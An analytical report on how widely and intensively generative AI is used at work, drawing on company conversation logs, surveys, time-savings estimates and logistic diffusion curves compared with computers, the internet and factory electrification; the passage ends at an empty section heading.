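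Anthropic compares places by dividing each one's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Denmark scores 2.1, so its share of use is about twice what would be expected from its working-age population. Among American states, the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in this score.

In January, Anthropic estimated that use per person could be equal across American states within two to five years, based on changes over three months. In March it revised this to five to nine years. The gap between countries was widening slightly, with the 20 highest-use countries accounting for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that countries with low ChatGPT use were gradually catching up. Each finding could be correct for that company's own product, but neither shows whether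 AI use worldwide is becoming more equal.

For its June edition, Anthropic began sampling conversations every day instead of taking a single week. A single week can give a misleading picture of typical use. In the daily data, conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May.

The June edition also linked a survey to the logs. Anthropic asked a random sample of Claude users about their work, then examined up to 20 of each respondent's sessions. Excluding people with fewer than five sessions left about 9,700 respondents. More than a third of them expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year.

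About 30% of these respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women, so their expectations are a poor guide to what workers in general expect. The survey is more useful for checking the logs. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic had observed Claude doing in their occupations. Anthropic suggests this is partly because the survey reached people who use AI more.

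### OpenAI's and Microsoft's logs

OpenAI publishes separate data for individuals and organisations. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 in accounts that people generally manage themselves. It probably underrepresents business use because it excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other multi-step work.

Work has become a smaller share of use in these individual accounts. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports that it fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), the decline continued until December 2025. But the number of work messages would still have risen between June 2024 and June 2025 if total messages grew by more than about 75%. Some workers may also have moved to enterprise accounts, which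 would remove their work messages from the data.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers organisations that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that an employer manages centrally. The number of tokens it generated for them rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organisations that had adopted it by June 2025.

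Suppose the early adopters generated 100 units of output in June 2025. By March 2026 they would have generated nearly 400, and all customers together about 700. The early adopters would account for about half of the 600 added units. An adoption rate would include none of their growth, because these organisations already counted as users. The most useful thing logs add to surveys is a measure of growth after a firm has adopted.

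Tokens do not measure completed work. During the period that Chatterji and colleagues studied, ChatGPT and related tools that are not agents produced the overwhelming majority of enterprise output. By June 2026, three months later, Codex, which is an agent, produced 64% of the combined total, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. An agent can generate far more text than a chatbot because it works through many steps, so total tokens can rise sharply when a few staff switch from chatbots to agents.

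The industry that appears to lead also depends on the measure. Arts, entertainment and recreation ranked first for ChatGPT adoption, manufacturing for the intensity of ChatGPT use, and professional and scientific services for Codex adoption.

OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) says that its logs contradict surveys that found leaders and executives use AI more than other staff. Six months after their organisation adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, early-career employees were sending 13 more messages a week than executives. But many surveys measure whether people use AI at all, while this comparison counts messages. Both findings could be true if executives are more likely to use AI but send fewer messages.

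*AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Microsoft's study of its workplace chatbot, compares the activities in the chatbot's logs with estimates of the work people do in banking, consulting and manufacturing. Many of the activities in each industry do not appear in the logs. The study also scores occupations by how relevant the logged activities are to them. Groups of office-based occupations score 40% or more, and groups of physical ones 25% or less. These scores show where the chatbot's known uses would fit, but they do not measure how many people in those jobs use it.

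### Testing the logs against a survey

Equitable Growth's paper compares the RPS with logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. RPS respondents give their occupation, then see the ten most important tasks that O\*NET lists for it and say which ones they do and which they use generative AI for. The researchers calculated how AI use in each source was divided among 332 types of task, then measured the correlation between the sources, where 1 would mean a perfect linear match and 0 no linear relationship.

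| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| OpenAI | | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic | | | 0.08 |

All six correlations are below 0.4, so the companies' logs differ from each other as well as from the survey. The main reason seems to be how models assign conversations to tasks. In OpenAI's data, 15.1% of messages fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Many more people edit text at work, but O\*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document.

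If a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tighten a paragraph of a contract, the model that classifies the message has no information about the user's occupation, so it labels the task as editing. In the RPS, the lawyer would probably report the same use under drafting legal documents, because the survey offers only tasks from the lawyer's own occupation. Editing accounts for just 0.1% of AI use in the RPS, which is a poor guide to how much people edit with AI. The 15.1% share for editing in the ChatGPT logs is an equally poor guide to how many users are editors.

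Management tasks, by contrast, are rarer in the logs than in the RPS. Directing an organisation's operations is the largest task in the RPS, at 4.1% of AI use, but it makes up 0.2% or less of each company's log. A manager is more likely to ask for a summary or a draft email than for help with "directing operations". In Anthropic's linked survey, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions.

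The low correlations understate the logs' reliability because a few very large categories dominate the calculation. A single task accounts for between 50% and 64% of the squared disagreement between the RPS and each log. Comparing only the rank order of tasks raises the correlations to between 0.62 and 0.69 among the three logs, and to between 0.35 and 0.57 between the RPS and the logs. The companies' logs are broadly similar in which tasks are common, but they differ in how common the largest ones are.

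Using nine broad categories instead of 332 also raises the correlation between OpenAI's and Anthropic's data to 0.94. Microsoft's data still match the others poorly, possibly because its product or users are unusual. Some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in use, since the Anthropic data date from March 2025 or earlier, before the first of the four RPS waves.

These errors matter most when researchers use logs to estimate which occupations are most exposed to AI. If a lawyer's request is classified as editing, editors will look more exposed and lawyers less exposed. Several studies of AI's effect on jobs have used occupational estimates based on Anthropic's logs. The RPS researchers think such estimates are probably inaccurate. Logs are a better guide to basic activities, such as writing or coding, than to occupations.

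### Missing non-users

Even a perfect classification would not turn a log into an adoption rate. A task's number of chats depends on how much of the economy's work it makes up, how often workers use AI for it, and how many chats they need each time:

chats about a task = amount of that work × adoption rate × chats per use.

Suppose workers use AI for 40% of their report writing and 40% of their debugging. Report writing makes up 5% of all work and takes two messages each time, while debugging makes up 1% and takes 20. Debugging would then produce twice as many messages (0.01 × 0.4 × 20 = 0.08, compared with 0.05 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.04). Someone with only the conversation logs might think AI had spread further in debugging, although the adoption rates are identical.

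The same gap prevents anyone from calculating AI's effect on the economy from logs alone. If AI raises productivity by 20% on average on the tasks people use it for, the total gain is 0.2% when they use it for 1% of their work and 2% when they use it for 10%. The mix of tasks in the log could be the same in both cases. A forecaster therefore needs a survey to find out how much work people do without AI.

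Microsoft tries to solve this problem by estimating how many people use AI in each country. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025. The rate was highest in the United Arab Emirates, at 70.1%, and was 31.3% in the United States.

According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft scales up anonymised data from its own platforms to each country's population. The measure covers only selected AI websites and apps, and countries with too little data receive a regional average.

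Microsoft's estimate for the United States looks far too low. In the May 2026 RPS, 62% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for some purpose, about twice Microsoft's rate for the first quarter. The RPS may overstate use because it recruits people online, but probably not by that much. Microsoft scales up from use on its own platforms, which could easily miss people who use AI mainly on their phones. Its estimates are more useful for tracking change within a country. They cover personal use as well as work.

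### Who publishes the data

AI companies have a commercial interest in what their logs show. In its enterprise reports, OpenAI advises business leaders to extend their use of agents, which it sells. Three of the five researchers behind the ChatGPT Enterprise study work for OpenAI, and the other two worked on the study as paid contractors. To protect commercially sensitive information, the researchers analysed a random sample of the public companies they had matched to enterprise accounts, so outsiders cannot use the study to work out what share of public companies are customers.

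The companies do publish some unflattering results. The share of work use in individual ChatGPT accounts has fallen, and Anthropic's January edition found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Counts of messages and tokens are also harder to distort than judgements about quality. Anthropic's success rates deserve more caution, because Claude judges whether each conversation succeeded, and the conversation may not show that the user later found a mistake in a spreadsheet or never sent the email Claude drafted.

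## How intensively is AI used where it has been adopted?

Conversation logs don't record the work people do without AI, so most evidence on how intensively workers use AI comes from asking them. Their answers show that adoption can be high even when workers use AI very little.

### How often and for how long

In three American surveys, far fewer workers use AI every day than use it at all.

| Survey | Any use at work | Weekly use | Daily use |
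|---|---|---|---|
| RPS (November 2025) | 41% | 35% | 12% |
| Census household survey (March 2026) | 55% | 38% | 13% |
| Gallup (August 2026) | 53% | 32% | 16% |

The daily-use figure for the U.S. Census Bureau follows from its finding that 24% of the AI users it surveyed had used AI every day in the last week. Gallup's weekly figure is stricter than the others because it includes only people who use AI at least a few times a week.

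Daily use seems to be growing faster than overall use. Allen cites a Gallup finding that 8% of workers used AI daily in mid-2025, when 40% used it at all. Daily users have therefore gone from a fifth of all users to three in ten. Ipsos, which also counts use outside work, found a similar shift. Among people familiar with AI tools, the share using them at least sometimes has hardly changed since November 2025, but the share using them often rose from 17% to 24%.

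Even so, AI takes up little of the working week. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how long they personally used it. Across the four countries, 28% did not use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour a week, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five. The average was 1.5 hours. About 3,000 American employees who answered the same question in December 2025 averaged around 1.8 hours. British executives' average had risen from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year, mainly because the share who never used AI fell from 45% to 25%. Among users, the average rose only from about 1.6 to 1.9 hours.

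The RPS covers the whole workforce. Users report how many workdays they used generative AI in the previous week and how long they actively used it on those days, in brackets from "less than 15 minutes" to "more than 4 hours" (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*). The researchers calculate the lowest and highest totals these answers allow and take the midpoint. By this measure, workers used generative AI during 6.3% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* In a 40-hour week, that is an average of about 2.5 hours per worker, or 6.4 hours for each person who used AI that week.

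### Functions and tasks inside firms

Firms that adopt AI also tend to use it in only a few business functions. In the Census Bureau's AI supplement, 18% of firms had adopted AI, and 57% of those used it in three or fewer functions. This means only about 8% of all American employer businesses used it in four or more. Firm size is part of the reason, because a three-person business may not have separate functions for sourcing, distribution and strategy.

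Workers' tasks show the same pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that in firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. About 65% reported using it for three or fewer kinds of task.

The finding that 66% of firms used AI only to assist with tasks leaves out adopters that noticed no effect. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* specifies that the percentage covers only firms reporting some effect on workers' tasks over the previous six months. At most 34% of these firms had replaced any tasks, and 71% of those that had done so replaced only a small number. So at most about one in ten of the affected firms had handed over more than a few tasks to AI.

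Employees give a similar account. In May 2026, Gallup found that 65% of employees at organisations with AI thought it had improved their productivity, while 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. More than 14% may have seen some change, since that figure leaves out people who agreed less strongly. But most people seem to be doing their existing jobs somewhat faster.

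### Differences between workers doing the same task

Equitable Growth's paper measures how much workers use AI within individual jobs, based on the RPS questions about the ten main tasks of each worker's occupation. Among workers who do a given task, the share who use AI for it is that task's adoption rate. Nearly 14,000 workers answered between August 2025 and May 2026, and on average they did 4.7 of the ten tasks listed for their occupation.

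| Adoption rate | Share of occupations | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | just over 80% | just over 40% |
| Above 50% | 40% | under 3% |
| Above 70% | 16% | none |

The researchers call this pattern "widespread but shallow". The tasks with the highest rates, reading documents for technical information and preparing research reports, only just exceed 60%, and nobody reported using AI to drive trucks or collect specimens from patients. An occupation can have a much higher rate than any of its tasks because its members use AI for different parts of the job.

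The paper's distribution of task rates implies an average task rate of about 20%. Since about 42% of workers used generative AI over the same period, a typical user must apply it to roughly half of their main tasks, but users spend only about 16% of their hours with it. Using AI for a task may therefore mean using it for a small part of the time the task takes, such as five minutes in an afternoon.

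The task someone is doing explains only about 11% of the variation in whether they use AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%, while adding the identity of the individual worker raises it to 44%. Some people therefore use AI for far more of their work than others who do the same tasks.

Learning could explain part of this difference. Among current users, those who were already using generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, after the researchers accounted for occupation, demographics and the number of tasks each person did. But early adopters may be keener on AI, so the researchers also looked for a reason for using AI that is unrelated to enthusiasm.

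The researchers predicted each worker's AI use from the tasks in their job and how often other people use AI for those tasks. Someone whose work includes data analysis and report writing has more reason to start using AI than someone whose work doesn't. The researchers estimate that a worker becomes 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to use AI for a given task as a result of using it for an extra 10% of their other tasks. They also estimate that using AI at work makes people about 50 percentage points more likely to use it at home, although the margin of error runs from roughly 25 to 75.

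These estimates assume that enthusiasts do not choose jobs with tasks that suit AI. The researchers could compare workers only within broad occupational groups, because people in the same detailed occupation do tasks too similar for the method to work. Employers may also buy AI tools for the roles where they are most useful, and a subscription could increase use across all tasks without any learning. This explains use at home less well, so experience probably carries over between tasks to some extent. If it does, many of today's light users will use AI for more of their work in a year or two, even if the tools stay the same.

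### How much labour does AI save?

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, put the time saved at 2.17% of all American work hours in the second quarter of 2026. The RPS asks people who used generative AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Non-users count as saving nothing. The total is the product of three factors:

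labour saved = share of workers using AI × share of their hours spent using it × time saved per hour of use.

| | Fourth quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI in the past week | 26.3% | 39.2% |
| Share of their hours spent using it | 15.6% | 16.1% |
| Time saved per hour of use | 0.34 hours | 0.34 hours |
| Labour saved, as a share of all work hours | 1.41% | 2.17% |

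The two middle rows come from dividing the survey's own totals, so they are not an independent check on the result. They show that the increase came almost entirely from new users, although FRED Blog says that existing users are using AI more heavily. Equitable Growth's paper also finds that weekly hours per work user stayed flat. An hour with AI saved about 21 minutes in both periods, even though the models improved greatly in between. Light use by newcomers could be hiding gains among experienced users.

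The estimate of 2.17% depends on several assumptions:

- Workers can judge how long the work would have taken without AI. This gets harder once they stop doing it the old way.
- They would have done the same work anyway. A manager who asks for a summary of a report they would never have opened has not saved the time needed to read it.
- They put the time they save to productive use, and no colleague loses time correcting AI mistakes.
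- The values chosen for the answer brackets are about right, and the online panel represents the workforce. Splitting the total into factors also assumes that users and non-users work similar hours.
- AI saves no labour when workers are unaware of it or when it runs without them.

Errors in the brackets could make the estimate too high or too low. But people who enjoy a tool may exaggerate its benefits, and some of the saved time will go to longer breaks or extra checking. The 2.17% is therefore best treated as an upper bound on the labour saved by AI that people knowingly use. Because of the last assumption, it does not cover labour saved by AI that people use unknowingly.

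The Census household survey gives a similar result. Of the workers who had used AI in the previous week, 25% said it saved them less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours and 15% more than four. Another 10% saved no time, and 3% needed extra time. If the top group saved six hours on average and the 3% lost one hour, the average saving was about two hours. Since 38% of workers had used AI that week, the saving comes to 1.9% of all work hours, assuming a 40-hour week. But the question is almost the same as in the RPS, so the two surveys probably have the same biases.

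European workers report much larger savings. Economists at the European Central Bank found that 52% of workers in 11 euro area countries used AI in 2026, on average about three days a week. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) puts the median user's saving at three hours a week, or 7.7% of median working time. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4% of all hours, nearly twice the American figure. The median user in the Census survey saved only one to two hours. European workers are unlikely to get twice as much from the same products, so the difference probably comes more from the surveys than from actual savings. Any of these estimates could be off by a factor of about two.

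### Heavy users

A small group accounts for much of the use. If executives in the two middle brackets average half an hour and three hours a week, the 7% who use AI for more than five hours must account for well over a third of executives' total time on it. Together with the 24% in the next bracket down, they account for about 85%.

Time savings are at least as concentrated. In the Census survey, workers who saved more than four hours were only about 6% of the whole workforce but accounted for 40 to 50% of all time saved, assuming they each saved between five and eight hours. The European results are also highly skewed. Human Progress' *AI Use Reaches a Majority of Workers in Europe* quotes the economists' finding that most users save a moderate amount of time while a small number report very large gains.

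Differences between occupations explain only part of this. Bick and colleagues find that workers in computer and mathematical occupations used generative AI during 15.1% of their hours in the second quarter of 2026, well over twice the national share. But only about 4% of American workers have such jobs, so they account for roughly a tenth of all AI-assisted hours. Bick and colleagues also report that workers in business and finance occupations saved 3.2% of their hours in the first quarter, compared with 2.2% for all workers. They put the savings in personal care and service at 1.6% in the first quarter and 0.9% in the second, so results for single occupations are noisy.

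Gallup's August survey found that 44% of technology employees used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. In every other industry, the share was between 8% and 17%.

### Measuring work that agents do alone

Hours of use are a better measure of intensity for chatbots, which people use by typing and reading replies, than for agents, which can keep working unattended. Suppose a programmer spends 10 minutes describing a software change, leaves an agent to work on it for three hours, and then spends 20 minutes checking the result. The RPS asks about time spent "actively using" AI, so it would record half an hour at most. If the programmer used to spend two hours discussing such a change with a chatbot, the survey would show a fall in AI use even though AI was doing more of the work.

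The question about time saved would capture some of this change, but its highest option is "more than 4 additional hours". A worker whose agents do 30 hours' worth of work a week would give the same answer as one who saves five hours. And if a company's software sends invoices to a model overnight, there may be no user to survey.

There are at least three possible replacements, each with its own weakness.

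| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hours | How long agents run | A faster model does the same work in less time |
| Tokens | How much text models read and write | An agent can use millions of tokens and still fail |
| Share of tasks delegated | How much finished work people hand over to AI | A count treats a two-minute task like a two-day one |

Tokens are the easiest unit of AI use to count, and agents already produce most of the AI output that OpenAI's enterprise customers generate. Allen argues that researchers need better data on the price and quantity of tokens, because heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify investment in AI. Token counts are therefore a good measure of demand for computing power but not of labour saved.

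The share of tasks delegated would be most useful to economists if they weighted each task by how long it would take a person, as METR does when it tests models. Suppose a department's work would take people 1,000 hours. If agents complete tasks worth 200 of those hours, and staff spend 40 hours instructing them and checking the results, the department has delegated 20% of its work and saved 16% of its labour. Employers could estimate the share delegated from their records of completed jobs. The RPS could provide some of the data needed by asking respondents which of the ten listed tasks AI now completes without help.

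### Which margin says more about economic change?

Equitable Growth's paper offers a simple formula for AI's effect on productivity:

productivity gain = sum over all tasks of (task's share of work × adoption rate × gain where workers use AI).

The adoption rate matters as much as the gain in this formula, but it can't rise above 100%. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers used generative AI in a given week, and these users saved an average of 5.5% of their working hours. If every worker used it and saved as much, the total saving would be only 5.5% of the country's labour. That is optimistic, because many of the workers who don't yet use it have jobs that suit AI less well. If the number of users stayed the same but AI did half of their work, the total saving would be almost 20%.

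So far, the weekly adoption rate has been a better guide to growth in total labour savings than intensity of use. Between late 2024 and spring 2026, labour saved grew by 54%, close to the 49% growth in weekly users, because hours per user and savings per hour barely changed. Adoption could also predict deeper use later, if experience with one task leads people to use AI for others.

The intensity of AI use becomes more informative once most people in an occupation or industry use AI. About four in five programmers and software developers already do, so their adoption rate can't rise much further. Yet the share of hours that computer and mathematical workers spent using AI rose from 9.7% to 15.1% between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Some of that increase may be noise, because each RPS wave probably includes only about 140 of these workers. But even a real increase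 of that size would barely change an adoption rate.

Comparisons between firms also suggest that depth of use matters. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a study that found no significant overall difference in productivity between euro area firms that used AI and those that did not. The future gains that firms expected were mainly at those making significant use of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that US firms using AI more broadly performed better commercially. Successful firms may have more money to spend on AI, so this does not prove that broader use improves performance.

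Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) calls widespread adoption "neither necessary nor sufficient" for broader economic impact. American figures support the claim that it is not sufficient, since a large minority of workers use AI every week but save only a small part of their time. Forecasters looking for signs of transformative AI can therefore learn more from the time saved per user than from another few percentage points of adoption. Users saved 5.4% of their work hours in late 2024 and 5.5% in spring 2026, though these surveys could easily miss the start of a rise driven by unattended agents.

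## Is AI spreading slowly by the standard of earlier technologies?

Generative AI is gaining users faster than computers did in American workplaces, and about as fast as the internet did. Depth of use is harder to compare. Electricity raised factory productivity only after firms had rebuilt their plants around it, and most firms that use AI have hardly begun to reorganise.

### The S-shaped curve

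A new technology usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of new users. On a graph, the adoption rate traces a stretched S. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace the economic study of this pattern to Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 fitted a logistic curve to the share of American corn land that farmers planted with hybrid seed. The formula is

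A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

A(t) is the adoption rate at time t. K is the ceiling, the level at which adoption stops rising. It can be below 100%, since some firms may never have a use for the technology. The midpoint m is the date when adoption reaches half its ceiling and grows fastest. The speed r sets how steep the curve is, so doubling it halves the time adoption takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. With a speed of 0.5 a year, adoption grows by about 65% a year in the earliest phase, and going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes nearly nine years.

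Economists explain the S shape in several ways. Firms may learn about a technology from others that already use it, in which case growth depends on the number of existing users. Or firms may differ in how much they stand to gain, so that each adopts when the technology becomes good or cheap enough for it. If the second explanation is right for AI, a much better model could raise adoption abruptly, and a curve fitted to past data would not predict the increase.

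### Fitting the curve to the Census figures

The formula can be rearranged as

ln(A / (K − A)) = r(t − m).

The left side rises by the same amount every year, so two observations and an assumed ceiling are enough to calculate the speed. The BTOS asks firms whether they used AI in the last two weeks. In Kent Applied's list of its results, 17.3% of firms had done so in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026, 0.88 years later.

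If the ceiling is 100%, the left side is ln(17.3/82.7) = −1.56 at the start and ln(24.6/75.4) = −1.12 at the end. It rose by 0.44 in 0.88 years, a speed of 0.50 a year. Adoption would pass 50% when the left side reaches zero, 1.12/0.50 = 2.2 years after October 2026, or around the end of 2028. It would pass 90% when the left side reaches ln(90/10) = 2.20. That would take (2.20 + 1.12)/0.50 = 6.6 years from October 2026, until spring 2033.

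If the ceiling is 50%, the two values are ln(17.3/32.7) = −0.64 and ln(24.6/25.4) = −0.03, and the speed is 0.69. Adoption is already at its midpoint and would reach nine-tenths of the ceiling (45%) 3.25 years later, around the start of 2030.

| Date | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| October 2027 | 35% | 33% |
| October 2028 | 47% | 40% |
| Start of 2030 | 63% | 45% |
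| Spring 2033 | 90% | 49% |

Two data points are too few to determine the ceiling, because the formula has three unknowns. Any ceiling above 24.6% gives a curve that passes through both. The curves in the table differ little before 2028, and a change in the survey's sample or wording could easily hide a gap of two percentage points in 2027.

The surveys in between are also inconclusive. From one 12-week round to the next, the average adoption rate grew by 5.8%, then 9.9%, then 12.1%. On a logistic curve, this percentage growth should fall from the start, whatever the ceiling. Growth may have accelerated because small firms began adopting in larger numbers over the summer, so that the national rate combined several curves with different starting dates. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which rounds are used. With a 100% ceiling, adoption would reach 50% in the summer of 2030 at the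 pace between the first two rounds, or in the summer of 2028 at the pace between the last two.

Results from the Census Bureau's older question, which asked about AI use in producing goods or services, offer a rough check. Tabarrok reports a rise from 3.7% of firms in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. With a 100% ceiling, that implies a speed of 0.52, almost the same as the 0.50 above. With a 50% ceiling, the speeds match less well, at 0.56 for the older question and 0.69 for the newer one. This doesn't establish that the higher ceiling is right, because the older question covered fewer uses and could have a lower ceiling of its own. If use in production levels off at 25% of firms and use for any purpose at 50%, the speeds are again close, at 0.66 and 0.69.

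Firms with higher adoption provide better evidence of where adoption will level off. More than half of very large firms in information, finance and professional services already used AI last winter, so 50% is not a limit everywhere. Among all firms with 250 or more employees, Willison's six-survey average rose from about 30% in January to 40.7% in October. If adoption among these firms is heading for 100%, it should pass 50% around spring 2027. But the national limit depends mostly on small firms, which may have less use for AI.

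Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that in a survey of executives in seven countries, on net only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years. Adoption in the survey is already high because it counts AI use more broadly than the BTOS does. If the executives are right, adoption by this broader definition is near its ceiling.

### Computers and the internet

How quickly a technology appears to have spread depends on the starting date. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) counts from the first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022. Its question about AI use was modelled on one about computers that had been in a government survey since 1984. By this measure, 27% of workers used generative AI after two years, and 25% used computers after three. If the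 count for computers began with the Apple II and its rivals in 1977, they would have taken seven years to reach 25%.

The working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concluded that generative AI had spread at work as fast as the PC. The 2026 journal version has higher estimates for the same period and concludes that generative AI spread faster. Later data support the stronger conclusion. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, Bick and colleagues found that 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Computers reached 37% of workers in 1989, according to Tech Monitor. They reached 45.8% in 1993, 12 years after the IBM PC's release, according to the education statistics agency NCES (*Percent of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers*). Even if the lower RPS result for August 2026, 40.5%, is correct, computers took at least eight years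 to reach that share.

But counting from ChatGPT's release makes AI's spread look faster, since some firms were using machine learning well before 2022. The logistic speed avoids this problem because it depends only on how long a technology takes to get from one adoption rate to another. The table assumes an adoption ceiling of 100% throughout.

| What people used | Change in adoption | Time taken | Speed per year |
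|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, at work | 25% to 37% | 5 years (1984–1989) | 0.11 |
| Generative AI, at work | 33.3% to 45.2% | 1.75 years (August 2024 to May 2026) | 0.29 |
| Internet, for any purpose | 20% to 60% | 5 years (from year two to year seven) | 0.36 |
| Generative AI, for any purpose | 44.6% to 61.8% | 1.75 years (August 2024 to May 2026) | 0.40 |

The speed of generative AI adoption at work is uncertain. Using the August 2026 result instead of the May one would cut it to 0.15, not far above the speed for computers. Gallup's series, which rose from 21% in 2023 to 53% in August 2026, gives roughly 0.45. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that AI is spreading much faster than the computer did.

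AI is ahead of where the internet was at the same age mainly because it started high. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, adoption for any purpose starts at 44.6%, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that the internet took about five years, and PCs about 12, to reach the rate that generative AI reached in two. Since then, AI has spread at about the internet's pace. The high start makes sense, because early internet users had to buy a modem and a connection, whereas by 2022 almost 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access.

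Low cost also makes adoption a weaker sign of heavy use. An employer in 1984 would buy an expensive computer only if it expected to use it a lot, but a worker can try a free chatbot out of curiosity. Bick and colleagues therefore warn that similar adoption rates for PCs and AI do not imply similar benefits. The gap in adoption is widest outside work, where 34% of adults used generative AI after two years and 5% used computers after three.

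Assuming a 100% ceiling can make a forecast too high, as the computer's later history shows. Someone who fitted a curve with that ceiling to the 1984 and 1989 figures would have predicted that 70% of workers would use a computer by 2001. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (2002) put the actual figure at 53.5%. A 60% ceiling would have given a prediction of 55%, but the 1984 and 1989 figures alone could not have shown which ceiling to use.

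### Lags across countries

Research that covers more technologies finds much longer delays. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examines 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. This lag runs from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, and the average includes many poor countries, so it is not an estimate of how long AI needs to spread through an economy.

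Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention in the data | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Newer technologies have generally arrived faster, but the table exaggerates the trend. The 4G data count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The lags also depend heavily on the starting dates. Solar power's lag is measured from the first silicon cell made in a laboratory, decades before panels were cheap enough for wide use. By a similar rule, AI's lag would be measured from the 1950s and would be among the longest in the table.

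How much people use a technology follows a different curve from how many people have adopted it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* finds that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve once intensity of use is measured. For example, a household connects to the electricity grid once but can go on using more power for decades.

This makes forecasts of how much people will use AI at work even less certain than forecasts of how many will use it. According to the FRED Blog, the share of American work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in spring 2026. That share will reach 20% around 2035 if it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year, or in 2030 if it keeps growing by the same percentage.

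### Why electric factories took decades

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard comparison for digital technology. His *Computer and Dynamo* drew a parallel between the two to explain why productivity grew so slowly while computers were improving so quickly. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how American factories changed.

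Factories that ran on steam or water powered their machines through heavy rotating shafts and belts. When electric motors arrived, many owners added them to this system, with each motor turning a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. This arrangement, called group drive, saved some energy but left the building and the order of work much as before.

The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts to support, a factory could be a lighter, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them and alter one section without stopping the whole plant. Factories then produced more with the same buildings, machines and workers.

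Owners had good reason to wait, because their old plants still worked and replacing them early would have lost money. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914–1917. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, a logistic speed of about 0.14 a year, compared with 0.50 for AI among firms in the BTOS.

Productivity grew faster after the redesign. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

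Wages mattered as well as electricity prices. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong incentive to save labour just as new factory designs made that easier. Ford's openness about its assembly line also helped other firms to copy it. The 40-year delay was therefore partly a result of American power prices, wages and investment at the time, and it does not establish how long a general-purpose technology must take.

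### The productivity J-curve

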